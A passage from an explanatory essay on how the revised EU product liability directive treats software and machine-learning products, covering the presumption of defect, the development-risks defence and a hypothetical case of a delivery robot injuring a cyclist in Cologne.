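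Under both directives, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The new directive explicitly includes software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". For the injuries the directive covers, this rules out the excuse that Matthias offered the lift manufacturer.

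Injured people still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and a defect in a neural network can be very hard to prove. The directive therefore requires courts to presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence:

- the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, especially because of technical or scientific complexity;
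- the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says claimants need not explain how an AI system's features make their case harder to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Courts must also presume a defect in some simpler situations, including when a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

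Suppose that in 2028 a delivery robot in Cologne turns off the pavement into a cycle lane. Marta, who is cycling there, swerves, falls and breaks her wrist. She claims €15,000 from the manufacturer. Her helmet camera recorded the turn. The robot's log shows that its sensors worked and that nobody was controlling it remotely. Its network produced the turn, and nobody knows why. The court has ordered the manufacturer to disclose its records, which contain 11 similar turns by the same model in the previous month, all with no visible obstacle.

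Without the presumption, Marta can easily prove her injury, and the video is strong evidence that the turn made her fall, but she would struggle to prove a defect. The manufacturer says that a careful robot sometimes has to leave the pavement, and that this one may have been avoiding something outside the camera's view. The 11 other turns make a defect likely, but a German judge must normally be convinced of a fact, and a fair probability is not enough. Marta loses because her expert would have to show what in the scene caused the turn, which would take long and expensive work on a network that belongs to the manufacturer.

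With the presumption, the same evidence can be enough. If the judge finds that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the defect and that the 11 turns make a defect likely, the judge must presume it. The manufacturer then has to explain why the robot turned. Its engineers can edit the recording and run the network again, as they could for a driverless car. If the turn disappears when they remove a toddler at the edge of the pavement from the recording, the robot was probably avoiding the child, and the judge may decide that there was no defect. If the engineers find nothing, the presumption stands and the manufacturer pays.

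The presumption would not help Marta if she had only the video of a single turn. Even if everyone agreed that the network was too complex to explain, the video would not show that a defect was likely. The rule will also make less difference in countries such as Ireland, where a claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not. The directive does not define "likely", so courts will have to decide whether it can mean less than "more likely than not".

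In Marta's case, the missing explanation helps determine who bears the legal consequences of not knowing why the robot entered the cycle lane. The manufacturer bears them because it sold the robot and is better placed than Marta to investigate it. The judge does not have to consider whether the robot wanted to enter the lane.

The directive still allows something like Matthias's gap in one case, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states can exclude this defence under certain conditions. The manufacturer has to show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, not just that it could not have predicted a particular turn. The relevant time extends past the sale for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, for example through software updates.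 The defence would be hard to sustain in Marta's case, because the manufacturer already had records of 11 similar turns.
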